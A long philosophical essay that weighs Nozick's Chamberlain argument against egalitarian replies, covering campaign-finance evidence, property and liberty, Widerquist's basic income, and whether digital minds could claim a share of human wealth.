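The affluent favour policies A and B more than the poor do, and the reverse is true of C and D. Within each pair, 20 points more support from the poor goes with an 8-point higher chance of adoption. But if we combine all four policies, support from the poor seems to make no difference. The policy that 30 per cent of the poor favour and the one that 70 per cent favour each have a 32 per cent chance of passing, and the two in the middle average 32 per cent as well. From the combined figures, Gilens would have concluded that politicians ignored the poor.

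This conclusion could be true, which is a difficulty for Enns. The chances in the table are what we would see if politicians paid attention only to the affluent, since adoption rises from 24 to 32 to 40 per cent as affluent support rises from 30 to 50 to 70 per cent. We would also see them if politicians gave both groups equal weight and policies that the affluent liked more had some separate advantage. Enns accepts that we can't tell from Gilens's data whether politicians respond to some income groups more than others, and that a lack of evidence for unequal influence isn't evidence of equal influence. He does find that policy follows the opinion of the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups.

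The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?*, asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion. Gelman finds it hard to believe that influence doesn't rise a great deal between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed, but said that nobody should draw conclusions about the super-rich from a study of the 90th percentile. Cohen wasn't worried about people at that level. Enns notes in his paper that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to count as affluent.

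### Very large donors

In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the government could not limit independent political spending by companies and other groups, and a lower court soon applied this to individuals who give to such groups. A working paper by Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025), *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, found that rich individuals spent much more as a result, but companies did not. The top 0.1 per cent of donors, about a thousand people in each election, provided 2.3 per cent of the money before the ruling and 15.5 per cent in 2018. Their average gift rose from about $98,000 to about $611,000. More than 12 per cent of these top donors were billionaires or close relatives of billionaires.

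To see whether votes in Congress changed too, Babenko and colleagues used a large survey asking people how they would vote on actual bills. Legislators voted the way their constituents wanted about 54 per cent of the time. After the ruling, agreement rose by 2.1 percentage points for people in the top three income brackets and fell by 4.2 points for people in the bottom three. The gap moved 6.3 points in favour of people with higher incomes. The change was similar in both parties, largest on bills about taxes and spending, and stronger among legislators who got more of their money from the biggest donors.

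This could just mean that rich donors choose politicians who already agree with them. Babenko and colleagues tried to rule this out by studying the deaths of big donors, which reduce a politician's funding for reasons unrelated to how he votes. Between 2004 and 2018, 338 of the top 0.1 per cent of donors died. Using only the differences in funding explained by such deaths, the researchers still found that legislators who relied more on big donors moved further towards the views of people with higher incomes.

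This is the best evidence here that large fortunes buy influence, but it has weaknesses. The highest income bracket in the survey starts at $150,000, so the study tracks the donations of very rich people but not their opinions. Republicans also won the House later in 2010, which changed the bills that came up for a vote. Comparing different income groups' views of the same bill reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

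In *Does Rising Income Inequality Threaten Democracy?* (2017), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, York says there is no evidence that the rich have more political influence when inequality is greater. Babenko and colleagues don't really contradict him, because the law on political spending changed suddenly in 2010, when the donors already had their fortunes.

### A cap, a tax or campaign rules

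Election campaigns cost little compared with a society's total wealth. Babenko and colleagues put total giving in the 2018 federal elections at $6.9 billion. American households then owned roughly $100 trillion, so this was about 0.007 per cent of their wealth. The same share of the fans' $10 billion would be $690,000. Chamberlain's $250,000 would cover more than a third of that sum, though it is far too little to affect the price of housing.

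A 40 per cent tax would leave Chamberlain $150,000, enough to pay for more than a fifth of all campaign spending. The 80 per cent tax would leave him enough to pay for 7 per cent. A rule that nobody may spend more than $10 on an election would put him on the same footing as any fan who could spare $10. So if the worry is about elections, a spending limit would do far more than a tax to address it, and would take none of his money.

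The evidence also supports such limits, because the influence of the rich seems to have grown when a court removed them. It gives much less support to a cap on fortunes. None of these studies compares a society with very large fortunes to a similar one without them, so we can't tell from them where a cap should be. Money also doesn't guarantee victory. Gelman points out that Andrew Cuomo lost the recent election for mayor of New York despite support from many rich people.

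Limits on campaign spending would leave the rich other ways to influence politics. They can buy newspapers, pay for research that suits them, or threaten to move their businesses elsewhere. A law that closed off all of these would interfere with people's speech and work much more than a tax would. A tax would leave people free to do these things, but the richest would have less money to spend on them. An egalitarian can therefore reasonably want a tax as well as spending limits, provided the rate is high enough to matter. In the United States, *Citizens United* also blocks the most direct limits.

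Libertarians who oppose the tax can fairly say that campaign rules would do more good and burden Chamberlain less. But then they have to support the rules, and so accept that the state may restrict how he spends money he came by justly.

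## How property rights also restrict liberty

Libertarians object that campaign limits and taxes restrict Chamberlain's liberty. Egalitarians reply that ownership also restricts liberty, because the law protects what one person owns by stopping everyone else from using it.

Cohen opens his chapter on this subject with a remark by the legal scholar Robert Hale. Hale wrote that a government that protects property keeps the peace but also coerces people who would use an owner's things without violence. For example, the police may remove a man who walks through someone else's empty field, even though he harms nobody.

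### One field and one walker

Suppose a village of 1,000 people has a field beside it. Ben wants to walk across the field on his way to work, and Ann wants to grow wheat there. The table shows what each of them may do if Ann owns the field, if it is common land that anyone may use and nobody may close off, and if the villagers share it and decide by majority vote how to use it.

| | Private | Common | Shared |
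|---|---|---|---|
| Ben walks across | If Ann agrees | Yes | If the majority agrees |
| Ann walks across | Yes | Yes | If the majority agrees |
| Ann plants wheat | Yes | Yes | If the majority agrees |
| Ann keeps Ben off the wheat | Yes | No | If the majority agrees |
| Ann sells the field | Yes | No | If the majority agrees |

Every property arrangement restricts somebody's liberty. Private ownership lets Ann grow her wheat in peace, but only because the law keeps Ben out. On common land, Ben can walk where he likes, and Ann can't stop him from trampling the crop. If the villagers own the field jointly, a majority of them can overrule both Ann and Ben.

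Cohen thinks the poor lack freedom, though people often say they lack only the means to do things. Nobody stops a man with a broken leg from crossing a field, but Cohen argues that other people do stop the poor. Freiman's *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, a draft reply to Cohen, quotes his example of a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Bristol. She is able to walk up to the train, but if she has no ticket somebody will stop her at the barrier or put her off. Cohen therefore compares money to a set of state-issued tickets, which allow the holder to do things that others would otherwise prevent. Jacobin's *A Lack of Money Means a Lack of Freedom* (2023) moves the sister to Glasgow and compares a traveller on the US no-fly list with one who has no plane ticket, since other people keep both of them off the plane.

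If Cohen is right, the 40 per cent tax transfers freedom from Chamberlain to the fans. He loses $100,000 worth of things he could have done without anyone stopping him, and they gain the same amount between them. Chamberlain's lost freedom is therefore not enough to condemn the tax, though this doesn't make the tax fair.

### Two meanings of freedom

Libertarians can reply that Ann's fence does not reduce Ben's freedom, since he never had a right to cross her field. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what they mean by freedom.

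Defenders of untaxed property might use "freedom" to mean the absence of interference, justified or not. In that sense landowners, tax collectors and jailers all reduce people's freedom. Untaxed property may still leave people freer overall, but nobody can know that without weighing the freedom it provides against the freedom it takes away.

Or they might mean the absence of interference with what a person has a *right* to do. The fence then costs Ben no freedom. By the same reasoning, a murderer whom the state has justly locked in a cell has lost no freedom either, which is an odd thing to say. The bigger problem is that freedom in this sense can't justify property rights, because we have to know what people's rights are before we can tell whether they are free. An argument that tried to use it would run in a circle:

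1. The state may not tax Chamberlain's earnings, because a tax would restrict his freedom.
2. A tax restricts his freedom only if he has a right to everything he earns.
3. He has a right to everything he earns, because the state may not tax it.

Critics find much the same circularity in Nozick's assumption that D1 gave people full ownership. Cohen also accuses libertarians like Nozick of playing "fast and loose" with the language of freedom. Writers can easily slip into this if they count every interference as a loss of freedom when discussing taxes, but count only interference with rights when discussing trespassers.

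A more careful libertarian might accept the first meaning and add that some freedoms matter more than others. *Mr. Morgan's Yacht*, an essay in a volume honouring Cohen, credits him with showing that property restricts the majority's freedom for the sake of property owners. But it argues that his bare notion of liberty may not capture why liberty matters. A no-parking sign prevents far more actions than a ban on a small religion, but the ban is much worse.

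This is a sensible way out of the dilemma, and it supports quite strong rights over some things. Ann's freedom to keep strangers out of her bedroom matters more than Ben's freedom to walk through it. That claim is harder to make about ten thousand acres of moorland. A 2003 Scottish law lets the public walk across most private land if they behave responsibly, and the owners may still farm and sell it. So the right to keep walkers out needs its own argument, as does the right to keep everything the fans paid.

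### Free action upsets property too

Nozick's argument that liberty upsets patterns also applies to property rights. Suppose everyone in a village starts the day with exactly what they are entitled to. Ben takes a short cut through Ann's field, some children eat her apples, and a traveller sleeps in her barn. None of them hurts anyone, but to keep people's possessions in line with their titles, the village would have to interfere with what people do.

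Chamberlain's fortune depends on this kind of interference. The fans put quarters in his box because nobody is allowed to watch the game without paying. If anyone could walk in and sit down, some fans would still pay out of gratitude, but he would probably earn much less than $250,000.

One can rightly object that trespass and theft are unjust steps, and that no sensible theory of property says they create new titles. But then the "liberty" that upsets patterns is the liberty to use one's property rights, and the fact that people would upset a pattern if they had such rights is no reason to grant those rights. An egalitarian whose rules include a tax can likewise say that keeping money without paying the tax due on it is an unjust step.

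Enforcing property rights still differs from enforcing strict equality. If all the villagers respect each other's titles, nobody has to correct their holdings under property rights, but under strict equality their trades will upset the equality and someone will have to restore it. Taxes reduce this difference, since people who pay what they owe can keep inequality within limits, but officials still have to find out what everyone earned. Mack (2022), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, also reports Hillel Steiner's observation that Nozick's arguments count only against applying a pattern repeatedly, so they give no reason to reject a single equal division of land at the start.

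### Why this doesn't show that shares should be equal

An equal division would restrict people too. Suppose the village divides the field into 1,000 plots and gives one to each villager. Each villager may walk on their own plot but needs permission to walk on the other 999. If Ann owns the whole field instead, she may walk on all 1,000 plots and the others need her permission to walk on any. Either way, if we add up the number of plots each villager may walk on without asking permission, the total is 1,000.

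On common land, all 1,000 villagers could walk on all 1,000 plots, which makes a million cases of someone being free to walk on a plot. Someone who wanted only to maximise the freedom to walk would therefore abolish private plots, even equal ones. If we instead counted the freedom to grow wheat undisturbed, common land would provide none. An egalitarian who prefers equal plots needs another reason, such as a principle that everyone should have a fair share of freedom.

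### Nozick's appeal to rights

Defenders of Nozick can reply that he asked whether anyone had violated someone's rights, not how many freedoms people had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought rights so far-reaching that he took seriously the anarchist objection that they leave no room for any state. His minimal state does not tax anyone, even to pay for the police. It charges customers for protection instead. If it forbids people to enforce their own rights by risky methods, it must compensate those whom the ban leaves worse off, usually with free or cheap protection.

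On this reading, it doesn't matter that Ann's fence restricts Ben, provided she has a right to put it there. This is a good answer to the objection that Nozick's theory fails simply because property restricts freedom, but the right to the field then needs a source other than freedom. Cohen thought Nozick's deeper premise was self-ownership, meaning that people have the same rights over themselves that they have over things they fully own, and he spent the next eight chapters of his book on it. Self-ownership explains why nobody may force Chamberlain to play, but it takes a good deal of further argument to explain why Ben must keep off a field that existed before he or Ann was born.

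Nozick's rule about risky methods makes Ann's ownership of the field look harder to justify. The rule requires compensation for people whom the state forbids to do something that only might violate another person's rights. Before Ann fenced the field, Ben could cross it without violating anyone's rights. Crossing it now violates Ann's right, but that is because her fence took away a freedom he already had. Yet Nozick would compensate him only if the Lockean proviso required it.

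Freiman, who opposes socialism, agrees with Cohen that Nozick judges taxes and property by different standards. Nozick objects to the interference in taxation as such, but he excuses the interference in fencing land on the ground that people end up no worse off. Freiman asks why, if the state may stop a trespasser because a system that stops trespassers is good for him, it may not also stop a gambler from entering a casino for his own good.

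### Whether private ownership leaves people freer

Freiman defends private property differently. He accepts that enforcing it interferes with people, but argues that collective property interferes with them more.

Freiman changes Cohen's example so that the workers on the train own it together. If the woman boards without their permission, they will remove her just as a private company would. So socialism, by which Freiman means collective ownership of farms, factories and other productive property, also involves interference. He then argues that the two systems differ in what they allow people to change. Under capitalism, bakers who each own an oven can pool their equipment and run a cooperative. Under socialism, a baker called Mayfield, whose fellow workers have outvoted him, may not take a tenth of the cooperative's equipment to start his own business.

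This comparison is not quite fair. If Mayfield had pooled his equipment with the others under capitalism, he couldn't leave with a tenth of it either, unless their contract allowed it. And people who own no ovens can't turn someone else's bakery into a cooperative without the owner's agreement. Capitalism lets *owners* collectivise their property, which is a valuable freedom but a narrower one than Freiman suggests.

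Freiman's other example is better. Mayfield has baking equipment at home, and his neighbour Waylon wants to learn the trade. Mayfield pays him a steady wage and sells the bread. Both want the arrangement, but a socialist state would have to forbid it. Freiman points out that many people prefer a wage to the risk and worry of running a firm, and that others want to carry out their own idea without putting it to a vote. A socialist who lets people choose their own religion and leisure would need a special reason to forbid these choices. This is a serious objection to banning private firms, but a state can tax Mayfield's profits without banning the arrangement.

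Freiman also answers Cohen's complaint that people without property are forced to work for some capitalist. He replies that if every firm were a cooperative, they would be forced to work for a cooperative. He also borrows Nozick's point that cooperatives may hire fewer people. Suppose ten members share profits of $100,000, and an eleventh would add $6,000 to the total. If he gets an equal share, each member's income falls from $10,000 to about $9,636, so they have a reason to turn him away. A private owner who could hire him for $5,000 would gain $1,000.

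Freiman thinks wealth is the best protection against forced work. The footballer Tom Brady, worth perhaps $200 million, was not forced to work for anyone when he came out of retirement. Freiman expects capitalism to do more than socialism to make ordinary workers rich too. He cites a fall in the share of income the average American household spent on clothing, from 14 per cent in 1900 to 3 per cent in 2018. If a state gave out sweaters by queue or lottery, it would still need force to stop people jumping the queue, and without a market price, nobody would have a reason to make more sweaters.

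This argument is strong because it uses Cohen's own idea that money removes interference. If sweaters become cheaper, people can take more of them home without anyone stopping them. But factories can keep making more clothing, so the clothing figures are weaker evidence about land, and cheaper sweaters don't allow Ben to cross the field. An average can also fall while some households remain poor.

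Freiman largely accepts the last point. He says that if capitalism alone doesn't make people rich enough to refuse bad jobs, the state could pay everyone a basic income without collectivising anything. He adds that Nozick couldn't accept this solution. So Freiman defends private firms in a way that is compatible with taxing Chamberlain.

*How Property Protects Liberty*, published on a libertarian website, argues more generally that private property lets people choose among a huge range of options, from the flavour of their toothpaste to the character of their neighbourhood. It adds that owning your body would do little for your liberty if you couldn't use land and other physical goods. That seems right, and it is both one of the best reasons to have private property and a reason to worry about people who have hardly any property.

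### Rules that people can rely on

Even if property restricts as much freedom as redistribution does, it might do so more predictably. Ben knows where the fence is and can plan his walk around it. Ann can plant walnut trees that take ten years to bear a crop. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that the village would give her field to somebody else, she would have only about a 35 per cent chance of still owning it at the first harvest, so she would probably grow potatoes instead.

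This argument counts strongly against redistributing land whenever somebody thinks the shares have become unfair, but only weakly against a tax at a known rate, because Ann could plan for that tax before she planted the walnuts.

Secure ownership can also make life less predictable for people who own nothing. Ann may let Ben cross her land on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, for any reason or none. A tenant whose landlord can end the lease at a month's notice may find the landlord's decisions harder to predict than taxes. Owners and tenants both benefit from reliable rules, and a long lease at a known rent would give tenants more of the predictability that secure title gives Ann.

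### Spafford's argument from libertarian premises

Some philosophers go further and argue that libertarian principles lead to egalitarian conclusions. In *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny*, Spafford starts from three claims that many libertarians accept: people own themselves, they may take natural resources only if they leave enough and as good for others, and nobody has to obey a state they haven't consented to. He concludes that people own only themselves.

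Spafford gives two arguments against owning land and other natural resources. The first is that taking ownership of them always leaves other people worse off in a way that is not allowed under the second claim, while taking ownership of one's own body never does. Nozick would reject this argument because he allows the benefits of private property to make up for the loss.

The second argument is about consent. When Ann fences the field, she gives Ben and everyone else a duty to keep out, which Spafford regards as a form of authority over them. If a parliament can't give Ben new duties without his consent, it is hard to see why Ann can. Since nobody asked everyone to agree to the first fences, nobody owns the land inside them. The same would be true of the metal in the fans' quarters, so Nozick's story could not begin with people who fully own their shares.

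A libertarian could answer with Owens's distinction between owning and commanding. Ann limits where Ben may go, but unlike a judge, she doesn't decide for him what he ought to do. People also give each other new duties all the time without asking. If I sit down on a bench, you acquire a duty not to sit on my lap. These are good answers for small and temporary uses of the world. But your duty ends when I stand up, whereas Ben must keep off Ann's field even while she is on holiday, and for her heirs after she dies.

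Spafford derives all this from what he calls the moral tyranny constraint. It rejects any theory of people's duties under which, even if everyone did their duty, one person could knowingly and at their own discretion leave others worse off than if that person had chosen differently. This explains why it is troubling that a man could fence off the last well. But it also seems to count against letting a woman turn down the only man who wants to marry her, unless missing out on a marriage isn't the kind of disadvantage that justice is concerned with.

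Spafford accepts limits on how people may use unowned things. He endorses luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck, as opposed to their own choices. Under such a rule, Ann would still have to leave some of the field for other people, so it restricts freedom in the plain sense too. Other philosophers, known as left-libertarians, start from self-ownership and keep private property on egalitarian terms. Spafford mentions Steiner, who gives each person an equal share of natural resources, and Peter Vallentyne, who thinks a society may tax away the full benefit people get from such resources without violating their self-ownership.

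### Widerquist on paying the people one keeps out

Karl Widerquist would also keep private property, but he thinks owners must pay for it. In *Property and the Power to Say No* (2006), he imagines a student who stops at a Small Casino in the Nevada desert. The games are unfair, but everyone chose to play, and anyone who dislikes them can use the open land for hundreds of miles around. The student sees no good reason to stop the players. Twenty years later, the Big Casino owns everything in the state, and the student can legally get food or a place to sleep only by serving one of the owners.

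Chamberlain's arena is like the Small Casino because people who dislike basketball can stay at home, but they can't avoid a property system that covers all the land. Anyone who arrives after all the land has been claimed, whether a child reaching adulthood, an immigrant or a digital mind that needs hardware and energy, is in the student's position.

Widerquist draws two arguments for a basic income from this. The first is that a free person must have the real power to refuse to work with others, and so needs enough to live on without their permission. The second, developed in *The Problem of Property* (2023), is that rights must be reciprocal. We can each respect the other's body, but if I own land and you own none, all I can offer in return for your keeping off it is that I would respect your property if you had any. Widerquist therefore regards taxes as part of the price of controlling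 resources that other people must do without, and argues that the revenue should fund the highest basic income a society can sustain.

The law protects anything a landless person manages to buy, so a libertarian will say that property rights are already reciprocal. But he has to buy it from people who have no obligation to sell. Similarly, a rule that whoever first sat in a chair may keep it for life would apply equally to everyone, but it would do little for someone who arrived after all the chairs were taken.

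The two arguments don't obviously support the same payment. Suppose income averages $40,000 a person, and owners pay only for the natural resources they control, which make up 5 per cent of national income on the estimate Nozick cited. Each person would get $2,000 a year, which isn't enough to live on and so wouldn't let anyone refuse a job. If it takes $12,000 to live, the state would have to collect 30 per cent of national income. Widerquist can try to justify the larger sum by saying that owners owe something for anything made partly from natural resources, since other people have to do without it. But most of that value comes from people's work, and a libertarian will ask why being kept off a field gives Ben a claim to the wheat Ann grew there.

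## Whether digital minds have a claim on human wealth

If Ann owes Ben something for keeping him off her field, human owners might owe something to digital minds too. Humans will already own the land, power stations and computers when the first digital mind starts to run, and it might gain far more from these resources than Ben would from a field.

Nozick raised a version of this problem earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in a passage unrelated to the Chamberlain argument. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarians want to maximize total well-being, so they would seemingly have to sacrifice everybody to the monster. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that such beings, which they prefer to call "super-beneficiaries", could become real as computer programs. They say that a simple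 utilitarian would have to give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once it stopped being useful.

Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, seem to let humans keep their wealth rather than share it with digital minds. As Shulman and Bostrom note, such theories often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as forbidden. Nozick's theory is one example. The egalitarian replies matter here because, if they are right, owners' rights are weaker than he thought. Nobody seems to have applied the Chamberlain debate to digital minds (a search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no examples), so any implications for them have to be inferred from the replies.

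### How digital minds could gain more than humans

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could achieve superhuman well-being. They could be quick to copy, cheap to keep alive and much faster at thinking. Designers could let them enjoy themselves more of the time, or feel pleasures stronger than any human has felt. They might have wishes that are very easy to satisfy, or unusually strong ones. They could have more of the other things philosophers count as part of a good life, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. The most efficient size for a mind might also be much larger or smaller than a human one.

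To illustrate how little digital minds might need to live, "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes a hypothetical case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life.

Some of these routes would not support a claim on human wealth. In one of the paper's examples, a mind's only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. It already has everything it wants, so it has no use for Chamberlain's money. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that easy copying would produce many minds, but not necessarily efficient ones. It also doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's, and asks for better evidence that digital minds would be cheap to run.

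Speed is the route most relevant to large fortunes. Once a human has good food and medical care, more money buys her few extra years of life. A digital mind could spend the money on more hardware and run faster, fitting many years of experience into one calendar year. Doubling its speed might take roughly twice the hardware, so it would keep gaining from money long after a human had stopped gaining much.

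### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025 with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20 per cent chance that one would exist by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Assuming the first appears by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

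The experts expected super-beneficiaries to account for much less welfare. Their median estimate was 7.5 per cent of all digital minds' welfare ten years after the first digital mind. The mean was 23.1 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures, but the most common answer was zero.

These doubts do little to weaken the problem that Shulman and Bostrom describe, because the survey defined super-beneficiaries differently. It counted a mind as a super-beneficiary only if it had more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, whatever it cost to run. A mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare that cost a hundredth as much as a human would meet Shulman and Bostrom's definition but not the survey's. However, the survey's forecasts may be too high, since Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

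### The exchanges that came first

Cohen's reply about consent is easy to extend to digital minds but does little to support their claim to human wealth. Unlike the fans, who bought tickets, a digital mind that starts to run forty years later had no part in the sales, so nobody can say that it accepted the resulting distribution. But libertarians never claimed that it had. They think the fans didn't need its permission, just as they didn't need permission from people in other countries.

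If digital minds have interests at all, they look more like Cohen's third parties, among whom he included people not yet born. Suppose a digital mind earns $100 a year and spends it all on computing and electricity. If rich humans want more of both and prices double, the mind can run for only half the year, or all year at about half speed. Its money buys less because of how much other people have, which is the complaint Cohen described.

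That complaint assumes the mind has an income. Most digital minds would start with nothing, because D1 gave them no shares, so they would have no share that could lose value. Their position is closer to that of the fan's daughter, who arrived after everyone else had received $10,000. Like her, a digital mind would find it hard to argue that the earlier exchanges left it worse off, since a different history would probably have produced different machines or none. The egalitarian replied on the daughter's behalf that her society had promised its members fair shares. Whether that reply also works for digital minds depends on how they came to exist and whether they are members.

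### What their makers owe them

A firm might make nine million digital minds in an afternoon, far more than the number of children any couple could have. If a million people own $10 billion and every new mind has a claim to an equal share, the firm would reduce each person's share from $10,000 to $1,000 without asking them. An egalitarian who thinks that people should bear the costs of their own choices has a good reason to resist that result.

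However, the minds didn't choose to exist either. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. This seems right, since a child matters no less if her parents were reckless to have her. But the principle concerns only how much a being matters, not who should provide for it.

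The firm that makes a digital mind is the obvious candidate to pay for its upkeep. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that whoever brings an AI with moral status into existence has an obligation to consider its welfare. On that view, the firm should pay before other citizens do, just as parents should feed their own children. Other citizens would become responsible only if the firm couldn't pay or no longer existed. Even then, they would have had a chance to prevent the problem, since it is much easier for a state to stop firms from making minds that nobody has provided for than to stop people from having babies. If the state lets firms make such minds and taxes the profits, its citizens can't easily deny responsibility for them.

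People might create digital minds without knowing it. When Caviola and Saad asked experts what proportion of digital minds humans would create intentionally, the median answer was 37 per cent, with many answers near zero and many near 100 per cent. A firm that created a mind by accident would have a better excuse than one that did so intentionally, but it would still have profited from the mind's work, and the mind would need just as much electricity.

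### Members of a shared scheme

Some egalitarians think people owe fair shares only to those who live under the same institutions. Nagel, for instance, argued in 2005 that demands for economic equality arise only among people who share a state. On this view, the fans don't owe strangers abroad an equal share of their wealth, and they might not owe digital minds one either.

But digital minds could easily be closer to the fans than human strangers are. Shulman and Bostrom expect they might work as administrators, advisers, factory workers and personal assistants. A mind that had scheduled a hospital's operations for ten years would have done more to keep the fans' society going than most people on the other side of the world.

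Rawls counted someone as a full and equal member of society if they had a sense of justice and could form and pursue their own idea of a good life. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that neither ability requires feelings, so on Rawls's theory an AI system that felt nothing could be a member. They don't think any existing system qualifies, partly because today's systems can reason well about morality but don't consistently act on that reasoning.

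Passing this test wouldn't depend on the capacity for pleasure, so a mind that felt nothing could pass, and a mind in constant bliss would fail if it had no sense of justice. Rawls also held that the weight of citizens' claims doesn't depend on how intensely they want things, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar regard this as part of what it means for a state to respect people. On Rawls's theory, a digital mind could therefore have a claim to a fair share, but a super-beneficiary wouldn't get a larger share because it enjoyed money more.

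It is less clear what a fair share would be. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply giving artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans, because artificial persons could split into copies, merge again and run indefinitely. Rawls assumed that people have roughly equal powers and need to cooperate because resources are moderately scarce. Digital minds would draw on the same supply of computing and energy as humans, but might not need human help to get it.

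Cohen argued in later work that principles that depend on facts rest on deeper ones that don't. A rule that every citizen should get $10,000 depends on the fact that humans need roughly similar things. The deeper principle might be that everyone should have a fair chance to live the life they choose, which could justify a very different sum for a digital mind, which runs on electricity.

A membership test is also suspect if the existing members control who joins. A company could keep a mind on an isolated server, let it deal with nobody, and then say that it had never joined society. An egalitarian shouldn't accept this excuse, because human law would still decide who may switch the mind off. The test seems fairer for digital minds that had built their own economy from resources nobody else wanted.

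### Hardware, electricity and the right to own them

Cohen's point that property restricts freedom applies especially strongly to digital minds, because a digital mind that has to leave every computer stops running, while a person who has to leave someone else's field can still stand on the road.

A digital mind also couldn't buy a computer of its own. As *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains, current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, and doesn't let them own or transfer assets in their own right. So libertarians can't give a digital mind the answer they gave Widerquist, that the law would protect anything it managed to buy.

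Libertarians have their own reasons to change the law. Nozick tentatively suggested that people have rights because they can shape their lives according to some overall plan, and a digital mind might be able to do that too. Legal personhood would let AI systems sign contracts, own property and go to court, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). The essay *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that AIs as capable as human adults will need rights of this kind, because protection from harm alone wouldn't let them pursue their own interests. Humans would lose only the use of unpaid workers. But the right to own property wouldn't give digital minds any, and a mind that started with nothing would still have to find somebody willing to hire it.

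A digital mind's claim to hardware is in one way weaker than Ben's claim to cross the field, because people had to make the hardware, while the field was there before anyone owned it. Nozick's medical researcher may refuse to sell a drug that patients wouldn't have had without him, and a chip manufacturer could defend refusing to sell chips on the same grounds. Digital minds have a better case for a share of sunlight, land and minerals, which nobody made.

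Nozick's proviso wouldn't protect digital minds, because its baseline is a world where everything had stayed unowned. A human could have gathered berries in that world, but a digital mind would almost certainly not have existed, since somebody has to build computers first. Owners could therefore claim all the sunlight on Earth without leaving a digital mind below the baseline. This is a reason to doubt the baseline, because a condition meant to protect latecomers should be one that owners could at least sometimes break.

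The owner of a computer has power over any mind that runs on it, since the owner can turn the mind off, copy it or change what it wants. Cohen worried about the power that comes with great wealth, but the owner of a single server has as much power over the mind running on it as a billionaire would. A law against deleting or altering minds without good reason would reduce that power, but taxing large fortunes wouldn't.

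### Minds designed to approve

Makers might try to avoid the dispute by building minds that are happy for humans to own everything. Suppose a company makes a million digital workers who all sincerely say they want no wages or property.

Shulman and Bostrom think that the case for preserving human property would be stronger if digital minds supported it, but they ask whether it would be wrong to engineer that support. Many people would object to parents who altered their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. A child would have had some character without the tampering, but a programmer has to choose between one set of preferences and another. An obedient child might also have to suppress other desires, whereas a digital mind could perhaps be free of such conflicts. These are good reasons to think that designing a mind's preferences needn't wrong it,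 but they don't show that those preferences can justify who owns what.

People's agreement to a deal is normally evidence that it is fair to them, because they would probably have refused a bad one. But the company's workers would have agreed to anything. If the company would have built in their approval whatever the terms were, that approval is not evidence that the terms are fair or unfair, because it is equally likely in both cases.

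Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively propose that AIs capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without giving it. But they don't consider consent a reliable safeguard, especially if somebody engineered it. One unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet employers' demand, creating an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented. They also suggest trying not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

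*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates a "start-up problem" with an imaginary company, OpenMind, and its AI, Emma. OpenMind could shape Emma to consent to her work, but she can't have consented to the shaping, because it came first. Her consent to the work would probably not be informed either, since OpenMind has to deceive her a great deal to give her the goals it wants.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it. This could help with those changes, but somebody else would still have chosen the earliest version's preferences.

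Other people shape humans' wishes too. Parents bring up their children to respect property, and what the children later agree to can still count. So a mind's agreement isn't worthless just because someone else shaped its wishes. But children can change their minds when they grow up, and few parents stand to gain everything their children will ever earn. A digital mind's support for human property would mean more if the mind understood the alternatives and could reject the arrangement without its maker switching it off.

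The workers' contentment does matter in another way. A mind that really doesn't want money loses little by having none, so there is less reason to give it any. But someone who wanted human wealth could just as easily build a million minds that longed for it. If it would be wrong to distribute the money according to their longing, it would also be wrong to distribute it according to the workers' contentment.

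### Permitting a transfer and requiring one

If the egalitarian replies succeed, human owners have no absolute right to block a transfer to digital minds, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to make one. A reader who writes a 40 per cent tax into D1 also has to decide who gets the revenue. She could reserve it for humans or include any being that comes along later, and showing that Nozick assumed full ownership without justification doesn't settle which she should choose.

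She needs a principle for that, and different egalitarian principles give very different answers. Suppose a human owns $10,000 and gets one unit of well-being per dollar. A digital mind owns nothing but would get 120 units per dollar. Each needs 6,000 units for a decent life. The table shows what each would end up with.

| Principle | Human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| The human keeps what she justly holds | $10,000 | $0 |
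| Each has enough for a decent life | $9,950 | $50 |
| Both are equally well off | $9,917 | $83 |
| Both have equal money | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total well-being is as large as possible | $0 | $10,000 |

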